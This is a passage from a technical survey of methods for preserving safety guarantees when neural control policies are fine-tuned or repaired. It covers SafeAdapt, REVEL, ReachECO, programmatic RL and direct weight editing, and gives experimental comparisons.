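SafeAdapt, the method that kept all critical states safe, computes a range around each weight before fine-tuning begins. It proves that any network with all its weights in these ranges is safe on the original task. After each PPO step, it moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest end, so the constraint holds after every update without another check.

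To build the box, SafeAdapt first lists the safe actions in each critical state. A network is certain to choose one of them if their total probability exceeds k/(k + 1), where k is the number of safe actions. With two safe actions, for example, a total above two thirds means that at least one of them has a probability above one third, while all the unsafe actions together have less than one third.

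Retraining can lower the total probability of unsafe actions and still lead the network to choose one. For example, a network that takes its most probable action chooses safely if its two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and its unsafe action has 0.40. If retraining changes these to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the unsafe action becomes less probable, but the network now chooses it because both safe actions have lower probabilities.

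SafeAdapt makes the weight ranges as wide as it can while the proof still holds. The proof uses interval bound propagation, which passes ranges instead of single numbers through the network to calculate the lowest and highest possible outputs. This applies the idea behind the margin condition more flexibly, since a weight that hardly affects the critical states can have a wide range.

Even with the constraint, SafeAdapt matched plain PPO on both new tasks, though it did slightly worse on an 8×8 version of Frozen Lake. In general, the box may not contain a policy that performs well.

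SafeAdapt would be much harder to apply to a robot because it needs a finite list of states and labels an action unsafe only if the next state could be unsafe. In CartPole, the decisive mistake may come many steps before the pole passes 12°. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the list of unsafe actions from a shield instead. A repaired program with a proven invariant could supply such a list, but the proof would have to cover ranges of states as well as ranges of weights.

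SafeAdapt builds on a more general method from *Provably Safe Model Updates* by Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025). The method works with any training algorithm because it only has to move the updated weights back into the box. They tested it mainly on image and text classifiers, where it generally matched or beat methods without guarantees.

The property they preserve is an average, such as accuracy on an earlier task. It also rests on a sample, so the measured error has to stay some way below the limit. For an error rate, a sample of N examples and a confidence of 1 − β, the necessary gap is

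√(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

With 1,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, the margin for sampling error is 4.8 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10 per cent, the proof must therefore show that no network in the box gets more than 5.2 per cent of the sample wrong. This guarantees overall accuracy, but it would not protect a rule that applies in 0.1 per cent of states. SafeAdapt avoids this weakness by listing every critical state.

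Interval bounds also become looser with each layer, so in deep networks the method may have to give the weights in the early layers such narrow ranges that they can hardly change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the boxes that worked best for the next task appeared early in the search, so the largest box isn't necessarily the most useful. Later on, the search mostly widened the ranges of weights that made little difference.

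*SHIELD* (2025), which is about classifiers rather than run-time shields, gives a condition on weight updates under which a classifier keeps its proven resistance to small changes in the input. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that show, without revealing a network's weights, that fine-tuning changed it only within agreed limits. Such a proof can certify d in the margin condition, but without L and m it does not show that the network still behaves correctly.

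Sometimes the constraint changes after the policy is in use, for example when a new obstacle appears. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original policy and its barrier certificate wherever nothing has changed, and updates both only around the new unsafe region. In cases where full retraining also succeeded, this method was 17.3 times faster on average.

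### Checking the network after training

After fine-tuning a network, an engineer can extract a new program from it and verify the program. Verification takes little compute if the program is small, and any counterexample gives a starting state from which to test the network. But a proof covers only the program, which may not reproduce a rare fault in the network.

Verifying the retrained network itself would show whether it still satisfies the constraints, at least in the verifier's model of the system, but verification can take too long. In 2020, Anderson and colleagues reported that the best available tools could not verify a single network from their control problems within half an hour. A method that verifies the network after every round of training would face this delay each time.

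Some tools save time by reusing parts of an earlier proof when the network changes. A verifier often has to split a problem into many cases. IVAN, a tool listed in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), starts with the splits that worked for a related network. This could suit fine-tuning, where successive networks are similar.

If verification fails, developers usually add the counterexample to the training problem, retrain and verify again. Each round may remove one failure and reveal another, so it matters whether the process is guaranteed to end.

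### Does counterexample-guided repair terminate?

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies a strict version of this loop. In each round, an optimiser finds the weights that perform best while giving a correct output for every counterexample so far. A verifier then looks for the input on which the new network violates the specification most. The loop ends when no violation remains. If it ends, the result is the best network that meets the specification, or at least a local optimum.

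| What the loop repairs | Is it certain to end? |
|---|---|
| Linear model with a linear specification | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron with a linear specification | Yes |
| Neural network with a bounded set of inputs | Unknown |
| Neural network with an unbounded set of inputs | No |
| Any model, if the verifier may return any counterexample | No |

For a linear model, the permitted inputs form a region with flat sides, and the worst violation always lies at a corner. The region has finitely many corners, so the loop must run out of counterexamples. The same argument works for a single neuron if the permitted inputs form a box. Larger networks are the most relevant case for control policies, but whether the loop ends for them is unresolved, because the worst violation can lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change.

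The choice of counterexample can determine whether the repair loop ends. Suppose a model with one weight, w, outputs w − x for inputs x between 0 and 1. The output must never be negative and the optimiser minimises w, so the answer is w = 1. A verifier that finds the worst violation returns x = 1, and one correction finishes the repair. But a verifier that stops at the first violation it finds might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. The optimiser raises w to each of these values in turn, so the loop never ends.

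In practice, this did not cause problems. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for aircraft collision avoidance and for recognising handwritten digits, among other tasks. Stopping at the first violation often took more rounds but less time overall, because finding the worst violation is slow. On the digit network, they saved even more time by starting with a fast search that can find violations but can't prove their absence, then switching to the verifier once the search found nothing more.

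These results are about a network's output for a single input. Verification is harder for a control policy because it acts repeatedly and its specification usually covers the whole run. The proofs also depend on every earlier counterexample staying fixed, which neither cloning nor fine-tuning in MORL's cycle ensures, so a later round could bring back a failure that an earlier one removed. Kresse and colleagues likewise point out that repair by fine-tuning guarantees neither termination nor even progress.

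The positive results are a reason to repair a simple program before returning to a network. Zhu and colleagues' pendulum program, for example, is a weighted sum of the angle and angular velocity. If the specification limits the program's action over a box of states, this is the linear case, where the loop is guaranteed to end.

### Shields during and after training

Retraining the network does not affect a shield's guarantee, because the guarantee does not depend on the network's weights. It still depends on the model, on starting inside the region that the proof covers, and on completing the check before the next action is due.

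The guarantee holds only for the network and shield together. Anisimov and colleagues warn that a shield can hide that the network no longer acts safely on its own. Counting the shield's interventions would help expose this. If the shield intervenes far more often after fine-tuning than before, the network has probably lost part of the constraint, even if no run has failed.

A shield can also limit what the network learns. When the network approaches the edge of the proven region, the shield hands control to the old program. The network then gains no experience beyond that edge, even if better and equally safe behaviour exists there.

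### REVEL

REVEL deals with this by replacing the shield as the network improves. At any time, its policy consists of a network f, a program g and an inductive invariant φ that proves g safe. Anderson and colleagues define the combined policy as

h(s) = f(s) if every possible next state lies in φ, and g(s) otherwise.

A worst-case model returns a set of possible next states instead of a single prediction, to allow for noise and for simplifications in the model. Anderson and colleagues built these models by hand from linear pieces. For instance, where the physics involved a sine, they enclosed it between straight lines above and below.

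In each round, REVEL keeps g and φ fixed while it trains the network f to imitate g and then improves f by policy gradient. The safety proof does not depend on f, so errors in either step cannot break the constraint, and REVEL never has to verify a network. REVEL ends the round by searching for a new program that has its own safety proof.

The programs divide the state space into regions and use a linear formula in each. To improve a program, the search cuts one region in two and fits a separate formula to each half. It keeps the cut if the new program is closer to the combined policy.

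The fitting resembles SafeAdapt on a much smaller scale. REVEL finds a box around the current formula's weights such that every formula with weights in the box is provably safe. It then takes one gradient step towards the network's behaviour, moves the weights back into the box if they left it, and computes a new box for the next step. Each box only needs to be about as large as one step, so REVEL never has to describe the whole set of safe formulas. Over many steps, the formula can still move far from where it started.

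Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with DDPG, whose reward included a penalty for violations, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep the expected number of violations below a limit, which they set to 1. DDPG and CPO each violated the specification on eight of the ten problems. The table shows their average violations per training run on six problems and the share of REVEL's training time spent finding new programs.

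| Problem | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL time spent on programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 74% |
| Noisy road | 1,130 | 8,526 | 93% |
| Obstacle in the way | 96 | 119 | 83% |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 8% |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 5% |
| Car racing | 4,956 | 22 | 79% |

The results for CPO are a reason to be cautious about constraints on averages. CPO was designed for safe learning, but on the pendulum it violated the specification about a hundred times as often as DDPG. These violations occurred during training, so they do not show how often the finished policies failed.

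REVEL's safety usually did not reduce its performance. It was competitive with DDPG or better on seven of the ten problems. It beat CPO on four and did slightly worse on two.

The cruise-control problem shows why it helps to update the program. A car must follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. In the runs that Anderson and colleagues plotted, the DDPG and CPO policies braked too late and crashed. With the original program as a permanent shield, the car braked earliest. With REVEL, it closed the gap faster and braked later than with the permanent shield, and still avoided a crash.

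Keeping interventions rare also tightens REVEL's regret bound, which is PROPEL's bound plus a term proportional to the probability that the shield intervenes. When the program acts, the outcome doesn't depend on the network's proposed action, so the network learns nothing from that step. Like PROPEL's, the bound assumes convexity, which makes it doubtful for many control problems.

REVEL's guarantee has limits. In the experiments, the proofs covered only a fixed number of steps. The worst-case model stays the same throughout training, so if it leaves out something that can happen, the proof may be wrong from the start. The user must also supply a safe program before learning can begin. A program extracted from a faulty network and then repaired could fill this role if a verifier can prove it safe.

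REVEL would preserve the safety property, but not necessarily the repair. Each round searches for a new program, which has to satisfy only the specification. For example, if an engineer had replaced the opponent's height with the ball's in a Pong program, the next program could go back to using the opponent's height. To keep this edit, the engineer would have to add it to the specification or remove the opponent's height from the language.

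## Methods that avoid retraining a network

The simplest way to keep a repair is to stop after the repair step and use the program as the controller. In MORL's experiment this would have given the better controller, since the Near-Optimal program scored 200 and the network trained from it ended at 176.8. The drawback is losing anything the network does well that the program cannot express. Zhu and colleagues' verified CartPole program, for example, took nearly three times as long to settle as the shielded network. Other methods train the program itself, patch the controller only where it fails, or change a network's weights by a direct calculation.

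### Training a program by gradient descent

*Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* (Qiu and Zhu, 2022) presented π-PRL, which trains a program from rewards alone. The programs consist of if-then-else statements whose conditions test weighted sums of the state variables. Gradient descent is difficult to apply to them because each test is either true or false, and because the number and placement of the tests must also be chosen.

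π-PRL softens both. As in Silva and Gombolay's ProLoNets, each test gives a value between 0 and 1, which sets how much each of the two branches counts. Wherever the grammar allows several ways to continue the program, π-PRL runs all of them, up to a fixed depth, and adds their outputs with adjustable weights. This turns every candidate program into part of one large differentiable policy. TRPO improves the numbers inside the programs and the weights of the alternatives in turn. At the end, π-PRL keeps the alternative with the highest weight at each point and trains the numbers in the remaining program further.

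The last step, which keeps only the alternative with the largest weight, can destroy a good policy. Suppose a motor controller blends two programs, with weight 0.6 on "output 0" and weight 0.4 on "output 5 if the pole leans right, otherwise −5". When the lean is clear, the blend outputs 2 or −2, which may balance the pole well. After the last step, the program always outputs 0. Further training can change that constant but cannot restore the test for which way the pole leans.

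*DiPRL* describes a remedy, which is to make the policy settle on one program during training. It penalises the entropy of the weights p,

H = −Σ p ln p,

which is zero when one alternative has all the weight. The share of the weight that the final step deletes is at most 1 − e⁻ᴴ. In the motor example, H is 0.67 and the bound is 49 per cent (the true share is 40). With H = 0.01, it is 1 per cent. The penalty grows during training, because a strong penalty at the start can fix a poor program before the search has tried better ones.

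Even a small entropy gives only a weak performance guarantee. The loss is at most ΔH/(1 − γ), where Δ is the largest difference in value between kept and deleted alternatives. With γ = 0.99 and H = 0.01, the loss can be as large as Δ. The bound also does not account for replacing soft tests with hard ones.

The table gives average rewards over three runs, where higher is better. In the last two tasks, a simulated robot has to jump hurdles or find its way through a maze.

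| Task | PPO network | VIPER tree | π-PRL program | DiPRL program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −63 | −68 | −89 | −80 |
| MountainCar | −99 | −97 | −172 | −111 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| LunarLander | 283 | 164 | 257 | 260 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | −780 | −1,107 | −444 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze | −657 | −997 | −224 | 220 |

Direct training beat extraction when the tree had a large distillation gap or the network was poor. On Acrobot and MountainCar, VIPER's trees did better than either directly trained program, so a good network is still worth imitating when a tree can represent its policy.

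DiPRL's CartPole program fits on one line. It pushes left if

−0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω > 0

and right otherwise, and it scores 500.

Qiu and Zhu reported that further training restored the performance of their extracted programs, but in *DiPRL*'s experiments it often did not. In the maze, the score fell from 363 to −506 when π-PRL reduced the blend to one program, and further training raised it only to −224. The results may differ partly because *DiPRL*'s comparison made the conditions inside the programs hard, while Qiu and Zhu left them soft.

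### Programs that call networks

Qiu and Zhu's best programs don't compute motor commands themselves. They choose among skills, such as walking up or left, which neural networks had learned beforehand. Their maze program has three branches:

```
if test_1 > 0:      95% up,    5% left
elif test_2 > 0:    95% left,  5% right
else:               87% right, 13% down
```

With these skills, the robot finished on average at 10 per cent of its original distance from the goal. It finished at 87 per cent with a program limited to weighted sums of the state variables, so most of the ability came from the networks. It finished at 33 per cent with a program extracted by imitating a neural oracle that used the same skills.

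A person can correct such a program's choice of skill without changing a network, but can't correct a fault in the way the robot walks. Even the choice of skill isn't easy to read here, because each test uses a weighted sum of six quantities, with weights such as −2.052 and 1.443. Qiu and Zhu explained the tests with maps of where each branch applies.

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, used no network. Their program handles job shop scheduling, in which each job needs a series of machines in a fixed order and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. At each step, the program chooses one of five rules that factories already use, such as giving priority to the shortest operation or to the job with the most work left. It bases the choice on quantities such as the share of machines that are free.

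The method, ProRL, makes random changes to the structure of the current program and fits the numbers in each new version by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to predict which values are worth trying next. ProRL then keeps the best program and repeats the process. The table shows how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones.

| Jobs × machines | Solver, one hour | Network that picks rules | Best neural scheduler | ProRL program |
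|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 0.02% | 17.0% | 6.5% | 9.1% |
| 30 × 15 | 2.1% | 17.7% | 9.5% | 11.3% |
| 50 × 15 | 0.0% | 14.0% | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 3.9% | 7.1% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

ProRL clearly beat a PPO network that chose among the same five rules, and it trained in about 22 minutes instead of 77. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which arrives only when the schedule is complete and gives PPO little to learn from. Neural methods that build or improve whole schedules beat ProRL on three of the four sets. ProRL fits a new program to every scheduling problem, so these figures measure how well it solves a given problem, not whether one of its programs would work in another factory.

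### Patching a network region by region

An engineer can keep the existing controller and add a correction that acts only where the controller is wrong. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) presents REASSURE, which does this for ReLU networks, which are linear within each of many regions of their input space. Given an input with a bad output, REASSURE finds the region containing it and solves a linear program for the best linear correction there. A small support network switches the correction on inside the region and off outside it. The repaired network is the original plus all the corrections.

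For example, suppose a network outputs 2x in the region from x = 1 to x = 2, and the specification says that the output must not exceed 3. At x = 2 the output is 4, so every repair must lower it there by at least 1. Adding the correction 1 − x meets the specification without changing the output by more than 1 anywhere in the region. It leaves the output unchanged at x = 1 and lowers it to 3 at x = 2.

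The paper proves that if the support network switches off sharply enough, the largest change REASSURE makes is no greater than that of any other repair that is linear on the region. REASSURE's running time grows polynomially with the size of the network and the number of faulty regions.

REASSURE's specifications concern the output for a single input, so someone has to know which outputs are right. Knowing this is often the hard part for a control policy, because the decisive mistake can come many steps before the failure.

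### ReachECO

Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, uses a failed safety proof to find where the controller must act differently. The name refers to engineering change orders, which are small patches to a finished circuit.

ReachECO applies to controllers that divide the state space into rectangular cells and take one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues' differentiable weightless controllers work this way. They are trainable circuits that compare every sensor reading with a series of thresholds and pass the results through layers of small lookup tables.

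The method begins with forward reachability. It covers the permitted starting states with boxes, each inside one cell, so that all the states in a box receive the same action. It then uses a model of the system to compute a larger box that must contain every possible next state, and another for the states in between. ReachECO splits the new boxes along the cell borders and repeats the step. If a step adds no states beyond those in the previous step, the controller is safe at all future times.

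When a box can reach an unsafe state, ReachECO searches backwards. In the cruise-control test, for example, a car approaches another from behind, and its controller chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. Full braking lowers the closing speed by 10 metres per second each time, a deceleration of about ten times gravity and far more than any real brake can produce. Suppose the gap is 9 metres, the closing speed is 40 metres per second, and the controller never brakes. The gap shrinks to 5 metres, then to 1, and then the cars collide.

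1. At 1 metre, ReachECO looks for an action that keeps the next step safe. There is none, because the gap would shrink by 3.5 metres even under full braking.
2. It goes back to 5 metres, where it needs two safe steps. Full braking leaves 1.5 metres after the first step and causes a crash in the second.
3. It goes back to 9 metres, where it needs three safe steps. Full braking leaves 5.5, 3 and 1.5 metres, so the search succeeds.

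In the real computation these are boxes of states, and every box that a new action can lead to must have a safe continuation. If no action helps from a state, ReachECO can add that state to a losing set. Later searches treat reaching that set as a failure and don't have to explore what follows.

A successful search produces a constraint that stores all the safe continuations it found. Constraints from different failures may conflict, for instance if one requires a car to steer left in a cell where another requires it to steer right. A solver therefore chooses one action per cell so that all the constraints hold, giving priority to actions close to the original ones. If no choice satisfies all the constraints, ReachECO moves the conflicting ones back to earlier steps and searches again. After each repair, it repeats the forward analysis from the first step that the change could affect.

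The finished patch adds a stored correction to the controller's output:

π′(s) = π₀(s) + Σ g_q(s)Δ_q,

where g_q(s) is 1 if the state s lies in the repaired cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the correction for that cell. Outside the repaired cells the sum is exactly zero. The controller already compares its readings with the thresholds, so the patch only has to check which comparisons hold, and it can do so while the original circuit is running.

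### What the theorems guarantee

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO is sound. If it returns a controller, the system stays safe from every permitted starting state for the stated number of steps. If the forward analysis also stopped finding new states, the system stays safe indefinitely. In tasks with a goal, the guarantee ends when the system reaches the goal. The proof assumes that the boxes contain every state the system can reach, so the guarantee depends on the model, as with any other certificate.

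ReachECO also terminates, either with a repaired controller or with the answer "unknown". Termination requires finite numbers of cells, actions, steps and starting boxes, a losing set that only grows, and a solver that finds a joint choice of actions whenever one exists. Each new constraint rules out the controller that has just failed, and there are finitely many controllers. ReachECO sometimes drops an old constraint to resolve a conflict, but only in favour of one that reaches back to the starting states, and it never drops constraints of that kind. Boetius and colleagues could not prove termination for counterexample-guided repair of ordinary networks with bounded inputs.

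The completeness theorem has stricter conditions. Suppose some controller with the same cells and actions can be proved safe using ReachECO's own calculations, including its final losing set. ReachECO will then find a safe controller if it tries every possible action during the search. Kresse and colleagues call this exhaustive search "largely aspirational". A weaker version of the theorem requires only that the search includes that safe controller's actions.

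The theorems do not guarantee the smallest repair. Finding it can be very hard even for finite games, so the solver stops optimising after 60 seconds and returns the best repair found by then.

### Cruise control

Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise-control networks that caused collisions in 12 to 33 per cent of test runs. Afterwards, all five had a certificate for runs of unlimited length, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

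For comparison, two fine-tuning loops used a verifier to find failures, labelled them "brake fully", mixed them with safe examples from the original controller, retrained the network, and verified it again. Both loops needed the exact losing set, which is known for this simple problem. The table also includes REASSURE and STLGym. STLGym fine-tunes a network with a reward for keeping its distance. An asterisk marks methods that started from a ReLU network.

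| Method | Losing set known | Certified | States with a changed output | Average change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 8.2% | 0.036 | 2 s |
| Fine-tuning with BBReach | yes | yes | 96.9% | 0.324 | 25 s |
| Fine-tuning with NCubeV* | yes | yes | 47.8% | 0.036 | 1,760 s |
| REASSURE* | yes | could not check | 1.2% | 0.003 | 88 s |
| ReachECO | no | yes | 12.6% | 0.057 | 19 s |
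| STLGym* | no | no | 41.4% | 0.151 | 47 s |

The share of changed states makes fine-tuning look worse than it was, because it counts any change larger than a millionth. The average change in output was 0.036 for both ReachECO and the NCubeV loop. The BBReach loop is the fairer comparison because it repaired the same type of controller as ReachECO. On average, it changed the output nine times as much as ReachECO did.

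REASSURE made the smallest changes. It started from a safer network, with collisions in 13 per cent of runs, compared with an average of 25 per cent for ReachECO's controllers. The available verifier could not handle the patched network, so nobody knows whether the repair was complete.

STLGym clearly failed to produce a certificate. Every version that Kresse and colleagues tested still caused collisions in simulation, so they did not attempt a proof. However, STLGym had the harder problem, because it had no guidance on what to do instead. When ReachECO ran without the losing set, full braking was its only alternative action, and that happens to be the right one in this task. With a choice of 11 actions, the search was feasible only for starting gaps of up to 30 metres. Within that limit, it took 29 seconds if it built up a losing set during the search and 163 seconds if it did not.

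### A car and a spacecraft

In Car2D, a car must steer past two obstacles. The original controller did not fail in 1,000 test runs, but the forward analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 of 40,000 cells in 42 seconds and certified the result. The test runs rarely entered some of these cells. The original controller may have had a rare fault there, or the boxes may have been too coarse to prove it safe.

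Docking2D is a larger problem. A spacecraft must approach a docking point while staying below a speed limit that falls as it gets closer, and the analysis ran for more than 850 steps. ReachECO certified all three controllers, in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no changes, and another needed changes in five cells. The third had violated the speed limit in about a quarter of its test runs from the permitted starting states, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells.

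Those 3,309 cells are less than 0.001% of the total, yet the patch nearly doubled the size of the circuit. A patch can therefore affect very few cells and still be far too long to read. ReachECO returns a safe controller, but not a short rule that explains the fault to an engineer.

All three tasks have only two or four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues wrote separate bounds on the motion for each task. The method also can't start from an ordinary neural network. In principle it could repair a decision tree extracted from such a network, because a tree with single-variable tests and fixed actions also divides the state space into rectangular cells. That would automate the search for a repair over many steps, but the engineer would then have to run the tree itself or train a network on it.

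### Editing weights directly

Cells and thresholds don't help with a policy that takes camera images as input. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026) repaired such a policy without translating it into symbolic form. The policy has about 3.35 billion parameters and controls a simulated robot arm using two camera images and a written instruction. Given the instruction "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", the original policy usually picked up the cube but dropped it before reaching the bowl.

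Abbas and Seraj replayed 21 of these mistakes with the same images but reworded instructions. When they moved "in the bowl" next to "the cube", the policy held on to the cube in at least 18 cases. It was evidently able to hold on to the cube, but had treated the original instruction as if only the banana belonged in the bowl.

They then changed the weights so that the network would process the original wording as it processes the clearer one. For each layer of the part that reads images and text, they collected the layer's inputs under the original wording as the rows of a matrix K. A second matrix V holds the changes that the clearer wording makes to the layer's output. The weight change is

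ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V,

which makes KΔW approximately equal to V with as small a change as possible. The calculation needs no gradient descent, and six recorded mistakes supplied the data.

Suppose, for example, that a layer has two inputs and its output should rise by 10 when they are (1, 2). With λ = 0, the formula gives ΔW = (2, 4), which raises the output for (1, 2) by 2 + 8 = 10. It also raises the output for (1, 1) by 6, which was not intended, and leaves the output for (2, −1) unchanged. An edit of this kind affects every input that the network represents similarly to the recorded ones, and unlike a guard, the changed weights do not show which inputs those are.

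In 128 new test episodes, the edit raised the number of successes from 27 to 106. It turned 81 failures into successes and two successes into failures. A random change of the same size had no such effect. The clearer instruction alone worked at least as well as the edit, with 57 successes in 64 episodes compared with 50, so the edit is useful mainly when the instruction cannot be changed.

The same edit also helped with two other tasks. Successes out of 64 attempts rose from 22 to 44 for picking up a pair of glasses and from 8 to 36 for putting the cube to the left of the bowl. Putting the cube to the right of the bowl still never worked. Abbas and Seraj had not predicted this pattern.

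The tests detected no significant harm on the remaining 13 tasks, but with 32 pairs of episodes they could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more, and some tasks had just 16 pairs. Simulation noise is the main difficulty, since rerunning the same weights changes the outcome in about a third of the pairs.

Edits in other parts of the network had side effects. When Abbas and Seraj put the same correction into the part that plans movements, the gripper closed at the start of 52 per cent of episodes, before the arm had reached anything. With the smallest possible change to the final layer, this happened in 94 per cent of episodes, and successes fell from five to none. A final-layer edit that was active only in states like the one where the original mistake occurred had 30 successes out of 64, compared with 55 for the edit to the image-and-text part.

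Editing did not fix most other faults. None of ten edits made the robot pick up a flat box, even though the best one brought the gripper to a workable angle in all 16 episodes, up from 9. In a stacking task, an edit cut the number of times the gripper closed on empty air from 73 to 5, but the number of successes hardly changed because the robot still could not place the third cube. Abbas and Seraj recommend editing when some input makes the network behave correctly and training when no input does.

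None of these edits comes with a proof. The margin condition could in theory limit the side effects, but current methods are far from producing a useful bound for a network with billions of weights and all possible camera images.

### When to return to a network

The best reason to retrain is that the policy lacks a skill. A patch can replace an action only if a person or some other source can supply a better one, and a weight edit can copy only behavior the network already produces on other inputs. Retraining by trial and error can discover a movement that the engineer doesn't know and the old controller can't perform.

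Camera images are another reason, because a policy that must recognise a cube or a pedestrian has no short list of variables for a program to test. Even with only four state variables, the docking controller had about 690 million cells, and ReachECO could handle them only because it explored just those the spacecraft could reach. One compromise is to use networks for perception and movement and a program for the decisions between them, as Qiu and Zhu did with their walking robot.

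The performance case for retraining a network depends on the task. PPO scored higher than DiPRL on four of the five simpler tasks in the table, but the difference on DoorKey was only 0.02, which many engineers would accept for a policy they can read and verify. The difference was larger on LunarLander and MountainCar. It is therefore worth running the repaired program before deciding whether to retrain, since the gap between its score and the network's is the most that retraining would have to recover.

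A network can be retrained without losing the guarantee. In the cruise-control test, both fine-tuning loops produced certified controllers, one of them an ordinary ReLU network. The loops succeeded because the right action in every dangerous state was known and a verifier could check the result after each round. In MORL's cycle, the repaired program could supply the right actions, but there is no verifier for the final network.
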